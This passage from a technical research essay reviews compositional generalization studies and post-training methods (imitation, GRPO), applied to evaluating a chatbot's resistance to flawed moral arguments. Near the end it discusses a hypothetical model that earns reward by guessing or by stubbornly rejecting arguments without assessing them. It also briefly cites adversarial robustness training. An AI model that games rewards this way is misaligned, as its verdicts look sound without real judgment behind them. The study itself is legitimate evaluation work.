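The objection applies only to high scores. If a model read thousands of analogies about autonomy during pretraining and still handles them badly after training on the other cells, its low score reflects a real failure.

### Replacing the familiar words

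The objection first arose over benchmarks such as COGS, which withholds sentences with "hedgehog" as an object from the training set. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) pointed out that a pretrained model's data very probably included many sentences in which someone sees or likes a hedgehog. They replaced such words with invented strings like "bahufowu", after checking that the strings didn't occur in the web text used to pretrain T5. T5's accuracy on the withheld cases fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

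Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to more models and datasets. The table shows their results for strings that alternate consonants and vowels. The GeoQuery split, like the hardest CFQ splits, maximizes compound divergence.

| Approach | COGS, withheld cases | SCAN, "turn left" | GeoQuery, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (pretrained) | 82.9% → 50.0% | 70.3% → 20.0% | 54.1% → 43.3% |
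| BART (pretrained) | 78.6% → 44.5% | 63.1% → 37.7% | 48.2% → 40.8% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 56.1% → 57.6% | 64.8% → 60.4% | 37.9% → 37.5% |
| One-directional LSTM, no pretraining | 21.3% → 22.6% | 61.1% → 69.4% | 35.8% → 35.9% |

The pretrained models lost between 7 and 50 points. The scores of the two models without pretraining rose or fell by at most 8 points, and the larger changes are within the variation between their training runs. With the invented words, the Transformer without pretraining overtook T5 on COGS.

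It is tempting to read T5's loss as the share of its score that came from recall. But an unfamiliar string could also be hard for a pretrained model in any sentence, whether or not the combination is new. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky checked this by testing the invented words in the same grammatical roles as in training:

| Words in the test | Role seen in training | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 97% | 96% |
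| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |

The strings were about as hard in familiar roles as in new ones, so most of the drop in this experiment came from the strangeness of the words rather than the new combinations.

The GeoQuery results are some evidence to the contrary. Invented words lowered T5's score by only 3 points on a random split but by 11 points on the high-divergence split, so the new combinations probably did contribute to the drop.

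In a second version, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced the words with new symbols added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining. T5 then scored 38–79% in familiar roles and 7–37% in new ones. A small T5 with full pretraining scored 28% on all the withheld cases, while the same network without pretraining scored 75%. Pretraining had apparently made the model worse at using new symbols, so this method lowers pretrained models' scores for a reason other than lost recall, and the low scores are not clear evidence of a failure to combine.

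These experiments are good evidence that exposure in pretraining can inflate scores on withheld combinations. They don't show by how much, because the replacement itself adds difficulty. The models are also old and very small by current standards.

### Pretraining without English

If pretraining helped only because models recall English sentences, pretraining on other material should hardly help with an English benchmark. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) compared networks pretrained on different kinds of data with networks of the same design trained from scratch. The SCAN figures are averages over seven splits.

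| Pretraining data | COGS, without → with pretraining | SCAN, without → with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English web text | 32.3% → 83.3% | 43.3% → 65.2% |
| Text in 101 languages, less than 5% English | 32.3% → 83.4% | 43.3% → 56.1% |
| Mostly program code | 32.3% → 82.6% | 43.3% → 66.4% |
| German-to-French translation | 62.7% → 83.4% | 59.4% → 70.6% |
| Protein sequences | 32.3% → 16.1% | 43.3% → 32.5% |

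The German-to-French model had no English pretraining text from which to recall how the word "hedgehog" is used, yet it did as well on COGS as the model pretrained on English. Pretraining on language must therefore also provide something more general, which pretraining on proteins evidently doesn't. It may be a tendency to treat words of the same type alike wherever they occur.

The gains should be discounted somewhat. The 32.3% is a weak baseline because large networks are hard to train from scratch on small datasets. The smaller translation network reached 62.7% without pretraining. The model trained mostly on code had also seen some ordinary language.

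The pretraining language may have mattered a great deal on the SCAN split that withheld "jump". The model pretrained on English scored 93.6%, compared with 9.7% for the multilingual model and 5.2% for the one trained on code. But the translation model rose from 2.9% to 62.7%, so even on this split, English text wasn't necessary for a large gain.

A model that replies well to an analogy about autonomy could be drawing on a particular argument it has read, on a general ability it gained in pretraining, or on both. The objection is correct that the score alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but that doesn't show that the model is only recalling an argument it has read.

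### Checks on newer models

More recent studies of models that handle images have tried to estimate how much exposure matters. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, examined CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. It used COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, as a stand-in for the training data and looked for object-attribute pairings. In one benchmark, all but 1.2% of the test samples contained at least one pairing that also occurs in COCO.

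Peng and colleagues found a second problem in the same benchmark. Each correct caption comes with a wrong one that swaps the attributes, and 79.8% of the correct captions' pairings occurred in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the wrong captions' pairings. A model could therefore do well by choosing the caption that looked more familiar. When they kept only the samples where familiarity did not help identify the correct caption, the ranking of the models changed.

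The moral split could have the same fault. If writers take their sound analogies from well-known debates and produce the flawed versions by editing them, the sound arguments will be more familiar to the model. It could then accept familiar arguments and reject unfamiliar ones without assessing either. Writers should therefore make up new cases for both versions.

Broad pretraining doesn't make withheld combinations easy. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) tests how well models predict the next step in a cooking video, such as "slice cucumber". Nobody can ensure that a pretrained model has never been trained on a given combination, according to the paper, so it checks indirectly by comparing a random split with one that withholds combinations. Pretrained models do better on the random split. If pretraining had made every combination equally familiar, the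 two scores should have been closer. But the gap may partly reflect the worked examples in the prompts, since examples from a random split can include the action to be predicted.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of pretrained image models. Pretraining helped, but even with the largest models, the classifiers generalized reliably to unseen combinations only when they had trained on a diverse set of other combinations. A developer's choice of later training data can therefore still matter a great deal after extensive pretraining.

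### Two different claims

A good score on withheld cells might support either of two claims:

- **Recombination.** The model can combine components that it has never seen together.
- **Extension of training.** Behaviour that post-training taught on some combinations extends to combinations absent from post-training.

The objection seriously weakens the claim about recombination. To support that claim, the developer would need to know that neither pretraining nor post-training contained the combination, which is almost never possible for moral arguments.

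Exposure to the withheld combinations in pretraining doesn't undermine the claim that resistance extends to them, because that claim concerns only what post-training changed. The developer knows which combinations the post-training arguments used and can measure the model before and after. If resistance to flawed analogies about autonomy rises although none of the new training examples were such analogies, training on other combinations must have contributed to the rise. Pretraining may explain why the effect spread so easily.

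This claim is also more useful to developers, because a company that wants a robust chatbot needs to know whether training on 30 cells improves performance on the other six, whatever the reason. Some researchers treat pretraining as an asset. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) relies on it to drop the usual requirement that every component in the test set also occur in the training set.

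A study of metaphors illustrates possible evidence for the claim. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell metaphorical verbs (such as "absorbed" in "the committee absorbed the cost") from literal ones. They removed every example of 30 verbs from this training, although common verbs like "break" and "carry" had surely appeared many times in RoBERTa's pretraining data. They withheld single components rather than combinations, but the same reasoning applies.

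The model classified about 83% of new sentences correctly for verbs it had trained on and about 72% for the withheld verbs, calculated from the reported precision and recall. Guessing would give about 50%. The model therefore generalized to the withheld verbs, but only partly.

When Kurtyigit and colleagues hid the verb from the model, its score on the withheld verbs hardly changed. It had apparently learned to use the surrounding sentence, which works for any verb. It also didn't score higher on withheld verbs that are more common in English (a correlation of −0.13), as it might have if its scores depended on exposure in pretraining. This correlation is weak evidence, because it covers only 30 verbs and a verb's overall frequency is a poor guide to how often it appears as a metaphor in the pretraining data.

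### Comparing the model before and after training

In an invented example, a developer measures resistance, meaning the share of flawed arguments that fail to change the model's judgment, before and after training on the seen cells:

| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen cells | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| Withheld cells | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Gap | 5 points | 17 points | 12 points |

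The raw gap after training is 17 points. But the withheld cells were already 5 points behind, perhaps because their arguments are harder or because pretraining covered them less well. The gap in improvement is

$$(92 - 60) - (75 - 55) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The training raised resistance on the withheld cells by 20 points, about five eighths of its effect on the seen cells.

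A developer could easily misread the 75% on its own. If the model had already resisted 75% of those arguments before training, the training would not have extended to the withheld cells.

The trained model should be compared with the copy from immediately before this training. A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering users, and it may score badly for that reason alone. But if the earlier copy has already had other post-training, that may have included moral arguments too. The developer should then claim only that the effects of the new training extended beyond the cells it included.

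Three things could still make the 12 points misleading:

- **Room for improvement.** The seen cells started with 40% failures and ended with 8%, so training removed 80% of their failures. On the withheld cells, failures fell from 45% to 25%, a reduction of only 44%. Measured this way, the training extended less well than the 20 points suggest, which is a reason to report all four scores.
- **Plain stubbornness.** Suppose the model's acceptance of sound arguments in the withheld cells fell from 70% to 50% while its resistance to flawed ones rose from 55% to 75%. Its average over both kinds would be 62.5% before and after. The model would have become harder to move but no better at judging arguments.
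- **Chance.** The split has 150 flawed arguments in the withheld cells and 750 in the seen ones. If the answers before and after training were independent, the standard error of the 12 points would be about 6, even without any variation between cells. Using the same arguments both times should reduce it somewhat.

Rotating the withheld cells also removes the effect of unequal starting points. It compares each cell with itself, so the raw gap equals the gap in improvement. The developer still needs the earlier score to tell whether training improved the withheld cells at all.

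The comparison can't establish recombination. Before training, the model may have been able to produce good replies to analogies about autonomy but conceded because its default was to be polite. Training on other cells could have taught it to stop conceding and give those replies instead. The training would then have extended usefully to analogies about autonomy, but the model would not have combined anything new.

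### Other remedies and what they cost

To test recombination itself, researchers have to find material that pretraining did not cover or train a model whose whole training set they know, and either option makes the test somewhat less realistic.

#### Invented moral vocabularies

A developer could invent a society with its own moral rules. Suppose that in this society, anyone who eats at another person's table owes that person *tavel*, and may not speak against them in public for a year. Training would include arguments about tavel from consequences and from precedent. The test would use an argument from analogy, such as the claim that accepting a ride in someone's boat is like accepting a meal, so the passenger owes tavel too.

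Pretraining text probably contains no analogy about tavel, but it contains a great deal about hospitality and loyalty that a model could adapt. The developer could make the rule stranger, for instance by having people owe tavel to anyone born in the same month as them. The model would then have less to recall, but there would also be less reason to regard the test as a moral one. A model might apply arbitrary rules very well and still be talked out of a sound judgment about lying to a friend.

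The experiments with "bahufowu" suggest a necessary control, which is to test fresh arguments about tavel that use the trained schemes. If the model does badly on those as well, the difficulty may be the unfamiliar word or rule rather than the new combination.

Xu and colleagues propose a test that withholds no combinations. They showed models all 16 examples of a rule that turns four letters into a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and asked for a program that reproduces the examples. A short, correct program earned up to 100 points. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter determined one row, 27 when each determined one column and 1 when each determined four scattered positions, although the rule was equally simple in all three cases.

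Leakage hardly matters to this method because the model sees every example. But scoring requires knowing the simplest correct rule, and no such rule is available for replying to moral arguments. A chatbot might also state an excellent rule for judging analogies and then fail to follow it in conversation.

#### Searching the training text

If the pretraining text is public, researchers can search it for the withheld combination. This worked for "bahufowu" because an exact string is easy to search for. An analogy about autonomy has no fixed wording, so finding one requires a classifier that recognizes both components, and such a classifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one document in a thousand, it will produce about a million false alarms in a billion documents.

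The search would very probably find real examples in all 36 cells, but it could still help estimate how common each cell is. The developer could then check whether the model does better on the withheld cells that pretraining covered most, much as Kurtyigit and colleagues did with verb frequencies. A strong relationship would support the recall explanation, though common arguments may also be easier. Such a study can use fully realistic arguments, but it needs a model whose training text is public, which rules out most of the chatbots people use.

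#### Small models with known data

The surest way to withhold a combination is to train a model from scratch. Pruthi and colleagues chose this approach partly because the training data of large language models are mostly unknown. Their main networks had only three layers and worked on strings of six letters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also used synthetic text, in which ten templates each pair a statistical pattern with the positions where facts appear. The model did worse when tested on new pairings of familiar patterns and positions than on the study's other test of new material.

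Such experiments can support claims about recombination that no test of a commercial chatbot can. But a network that has only processed six-letter strings can't follow an argument about a son's career, so the results may not carry over to moral persuasion. Pruthi and colleagues found some continuity with larger models. When they trained Llama 3 8B further on a programming task, it did significantly better if that training included equivalents of the test programs, even after all its earlier pretraining.

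A compromise would be to pretrain a medium-sized model on ordinary text after filtering out one combination, such as all analogies about autonomy. The model could then still understand real moral arguments. The filter would have to be extremely thorough, because even a few missed examples matter, and it would also delete many harmless texts about freedom and choice. Pretraining even a medium-sized model is expensive, and rotating through six withheld sets would require six pretraining runs.

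## How current language models handle combinations absent from post-training

Since late 2025, several research groups have post-trained language models on some combinations and tested them on others. Their tasks include string puzzles, arithmetic and questions about invented people, all far from moral persuasion. The results still give a developer some idea of how a model will do on the withheld combinations in the moral split, and which kinds of training work best for them.

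The experiments use the two kinds of post-training described in the background section: imitation of example replies, also called *supervised fine-tuning*, and reinforcement learning. For the latter, most of them use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, often eight, and GRPO compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

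$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two of eight replies to a flawed analogy correctly reject it. A right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The two right replies get a value of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the six wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight replies are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

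### Training on single components

A developer might teach each component separately, with some exercises on spotting bad analogies and others on recognizing harm, and hope the model will combine them. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way. A problem applies several functions in a row, and the model has to work out the final string.

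The model first imitated worked solutions to problems with three functions. It then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or combinations of three. The test used new combinations of four functions.

| Training | Accuracy on new combinations of four |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on combinations of three | 42.6% |

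Training on combinations gave a 28-point advantage over training on single functions. Part of this advantage may come from extra practice, since a problem with three functions exercises three times as many as a problem with one. Part may also come from length, since the three-function problems are closer in length to the test problems.

In a further experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, along with every combination that contained them. Imitation training had already covered these functions, but the model still did worse on problems that used them than a model whose reinforcement learning included everything. Adding back isolated examples of the functions helped little on longer problems, whereas adding back combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. They found the same pattern when they removed a way of passing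 results between functions, such as sending the output of step 1 directly to step 3.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same imbalance in programming tasks. In a single-step task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A combined task adds further steps, such as deleting the first item and then inserting a 5. Reinforcement learning on single steps improved performance little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Models trained on the sequences improved at them and did about as well on single steps as models trained directly on single steps. This held for models from three developers, and a small pilot with requests to call software tools suggested the same pattern.

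He and colleagues explain the imbalance with a bound on how often a model fails a combined task:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on single-step exercises, and $C$ measures how much more often a situation comes up during a combined task than in the exercises. Suppose every combined task includes a deletion from a one-item list, but only 1% of the exercises do. Then $C$ is at least 100. A model with a 1% error rate could be making all its errors in that situation, and so fail every combined task.

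Cheng, Yin and colleagues (*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, 2025) seem to disagree, since they recommend teaching single skills before combining them. They wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions such as what the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor does for a living. The prompt supplies some of the facts, and the model has to recall the rest from training. Each question follows a path of relations, here from chief editor to business partner to occupation. The withheld combinations are paths that don't occur in the training questions, although every relation in them does.

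A small model that had learned to recall facts and to use facts from the prompt, but only separately, correctly answered 28.2% of questions on the withheld combinations. Here too, training on the separate skills did not substitute for training on combined examples. Reinforcement learning on the separate skills left accuracy at 28.3%, while reinforcement learning on 12,800 questions that combine the skills raised it to 60.9%.

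Cheng and colleagues also tested whether single skills are a better starting point than combined questions. They compared models that imitated one or the other before reinforcement learning on combined questions. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Imitation stage | Seen paths | Withheld combinations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 80.3% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Single skills | 83.1% | 66.3% | 48.8% |

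Training on single skills first raised scores by 17 points when a path contained a relation missing from all training questions, but made no clear difference on withheld combinations. With a small Llama model, it lowered the score on withheld combinations from 71.5% to 58.8%. These results are a reason to train on complete arguments for the moral split. Exercises on components might help more with the separate test that uses an unfamiliar scheme.

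### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Two of these studies report scores on both seen and withheld combinations, before and after reinforcement learning, so the generalization gap can be calculated.

| Task | Training | Seen | Withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three string functions (Kong and colleagues) | Imitation | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98% | 55% | 43 points |
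| Biographies (Cheng and colleagues) | Imitation of combined questions | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% | 12 points |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on withheld combinations in both studies. With the biographies, it raised the scores on seen combinations just as much, so the gap between the two did not narrow. The gap did narrow for string functions, though partly because the seen score had little room left to rise.

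The gains were smaller on established benchmarks. Fu and Liu compared imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, using a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's score from 81.1% to 83.1% on CFQ's hardest splits and from 81.1% to 83.9% on COGS. The Qwen model gained less than two points on each. Reinforcement learning was unstable without prior imitation.

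Fu and Liu also checked whether reinforcement learning had taught the models to do anything they couldn't already do. They let the Llama model answer each question ten times and counted a question as solved if any answer was right.

| Test | Attempts | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, third hard split | 1 | 77.9% | 81.6% |
| | 10 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| SCAN, long outputs | 1 | 11.0% | 18.6% |
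| | 10 | 23.8% | 23.8% |

With ten attempts, the difference disappears. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to give a correct answer it could already produce. After imitation alone, wrong answers contained more short sequences that were common in the training data but didn't belong in the correct answer, which suggests that these familiar sequences had kept the model from answering correctly. Similarly, a chatbot might give a stock reply from training even when it could produce a suitable reply to a new argument.

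Cheng and colleagues found something similar, but only in models that had imitated combined questions, where the scores before and after reinforcement learning met at about 32 attempts. Models that had learned only the single skills still scored higher after reinforcement learning on combined questions, even with 512 attempts. This is consistent with Fu and Liu's result, because their models had also imitated combined examples. Whether a model could already combine components before reinforcement learning matters little to a user, who normally sees only one reply. It matters more for the claim that training taught the model to combine them, since a model that succeeds within ten attempts before reinforcement learning could already do so.

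Imitation does better on withheld combinations than some of these papers suggest. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained by imitation on about 180,000 combined questions scored 76% on withheld combinations. They report that its score fell from 90% to 18% and conclude that imitation leads to memorization, but the 18% is its score on unseen relations. Imitation training on a mixture of single-skill and combined questions also did about as well on withheld combinations (62.9%) as training on single skills followed by reinforcement learning (60.9%).

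The choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the method. Kong and colleagues varied the overlap between the combinations used for imitation and those used for reinforcement learning. The amount of overlap hardly affected scores on seen combinations. On unseen combinations, models did best when the two stages shared none, and worst when the imitation stage included every combination used in the reinforcement stage. A developer could apply this to the moral split by using 15 of its 30 training cells for imitation and the other 15 for reinforcement learning, with every scheme and consideration appearing in both halves.

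The imitation stage should still cover every component. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of that stage, accuracy on unseen combinations of three functions was 36% after reinforcement learning instead of 55%, even though the reinforcement stage included all the functions.

Overall, reinforcement learning after imitation seems to help with withheld combinations, though the gain ranges from one point to more than 30. Many of these comparisons give it an advantage, because the model that goes through both stages gets more training in total.

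### Longer chains and new structures

The moral split has a separate test for longer chains, such as a slippery slope with an analogy as one step. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of maths problems. It joins two problems by using the answer to one as a quantity in the other, so the model has to solve the first before it can solve the second. For example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, and the answer is 7. The combined problem calls this sum $X$ and replaces a 1 in the second problem with $Y$, where $Y$ is 6 less than $X$.

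Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one set of models on the original problems and another on pairs, with the same number of training updates. They then tested both on chains of three problems, which neither set had trained on.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
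| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs clearly carried over to chains of three. The models trained on single problems also solved many chains, so training on single components helped more here than in the string puzzles, perhaps because the models had already had a lot of practice with multi-step maths in pretraining.

The link between the two problems seems to be essential. With 12,000 training examples, the smallest model averaged 30.3% on six standard maths and science tests after training on linked pairs, 28.1% after training on the original problems, and 24.8% after training on unlinked pairs, which only put two problems in one prompt. If the same is true of arguments, training on an analogy followed by an unrelated slippery slope would prepare a model poorly for the objection about the sick dog and the resit, where the slippery slope depends on the analogy.

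A chain of three is only one link longer than the pairs used in training, and larger increases in length are harder. Even after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score, Fu and Liu's two models solved only 18.5% and 22.7% of the commands in SCAN's length split, and accuracy fell further as the outputs grew longer. He et al. found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on longer tasks than models trained by imitation, but still lost accuracy.

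Length and structure can be hard to separate, because longer problems usually have new structures too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated them using the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen models on puzzles with three or four numbers, using only reinforcement learning.

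To test new structures at a familiar length, they removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including longer versions such as A/B + C + D. Before training, the models could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for puzzles that called for them. Training still taught the smallest model when to use them. This is probably the closest of these results to a withheld cell in the moral split, because the number of components stays the same and only their arrangement is new.

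The models had only partial success on longer puzzles. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 94 to 98% of those with four numbers, 68 to 75% with five and 41 to 45% with six. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, so scores for a single attempt would be lower.

Some structures remained unreliable even at a length used in training. The next table shows how often a model's answers were correct when they used each structure, for four-number expressions whose main operation is division.

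| Structure | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Complex part first | (A × B − C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Complex part last | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last row to having to plan ahead. A model that writes "A /" has committed to a division before writing the complex part. They call this a fundamental barrier, which seems too strong. The smallest model did 16 points worse when the complex part came last than when it came first, but the largest did 3 points worse. When the main operation was subtraction, the largest model did slightly better with the complex part last (86% compared with 84%).

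The same explanation might apply to a chatbot that begins its reply with a verdict and then examines the argument. This is speculation, but a developer could easily test it by asking for the verdict first in some prompts and last in others.

### Applying the results to moral arguments

These studies suggest that a model trained on complete arguments from 30 cells would also improve on the six withheld cells, though probably by less than on the seen ones. The difference is hard to predict because the two gaps after reinforcement learning were 12 and 43 points. Most of the models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and current chatbots may do better. Chatbots have also seen many moral arguments in pretraining, whereas the people in the biographies were invented and therefore new to the models.

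These tasks also differ from moral arguments in two important ways. First, a correct answer in these tasks reveals more about the reasoning behind it. In Xu and colleagues' maths chains, only 0.43% of replies reached the right final answer after getting the first problem wrong, so rewarding the final answer also rewarded good intermediate steps. With a moral argument, a model only has to decide whether to change its judgment, and it can make the right choice for a bad reason or for none.

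Kong and colleagues show why this matters. Rewarding final answers makes a step in the reasoning more common only if replies that include the step succeed more often than replies that don't. Suppose a model checks whether the cases in an analogy are alike in a share $p$ of its replies. If $a$ is the success rate with the check and $b$ the success rate without it, then the share of successful replies that include the check is

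$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The following figures are invented, with $p$ at 20%:

| Task | Success with the needed check | Success without it | Successful replies that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Moral argument, model guesses without the check | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| Flawed moral argument, stubborn model | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Sound moral argument, stubborn model | 90% | 5% | 82% |

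In the string puzzle, reward strongly favours making the needed check. With moral arguments, it favours checking much less, because a model that guesses is right half the time. A stubborn model rejects nearly every flawed argument without checking, and training on flawed arguments alone would slightly discourage it from checking. Adding sound arguments corrects this, because the stubborn model gets almost all of them wrong unless it checks. This is another reason to include both sound and flawed arguments in every cell.

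The arguments also have to be hard enough. In one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the share of problems the model solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps and levelled off at about 75%. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems. A chatbot that already rejects most clumsy arguments would likewise learn little from more of them.

A developer could reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts, but a person or a model would have to judge the reasons. Using the model's own judgments is risky, since self-judged training on moral dilemmas made one small model more consistent without making it a better judge. Having people check a sample of the rewarded replies would be safer, particularly if they check whether the model asked the right critical question.

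Components of moral arguments also differ from string functions. A string function does the same thing wherever it occurs, whereas loyalty can count for an act in one case and against it in another. String functions can also occur alone, but every moral argument needs both an inference pattern and something to apply it to. Training on single components would therefore have to use exercises such as naming an argument's scheme or judging whether two cases are alike. The results with string functions and lists are a reason not to rely on such exercises alone, but they don't rule out using the exercises alongside complete arguments.

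Studies of resistance to pressure are closer in subject, but they usually withhold something other than combinations. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models both to resist and to accept persuasion and withheld trivia questions from training, so their results show that the effect extends to new questions, not to new combinations of argument components. In safety research, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that training on varied combinations of known components made models substantially more robust to unseen cases, with few unnecessary refusals. That is encouraging for the moral split, but safety training mostly teaches a model when to refuse, while a model that handles moral arguments well must also change its judgment when an argument is sound.
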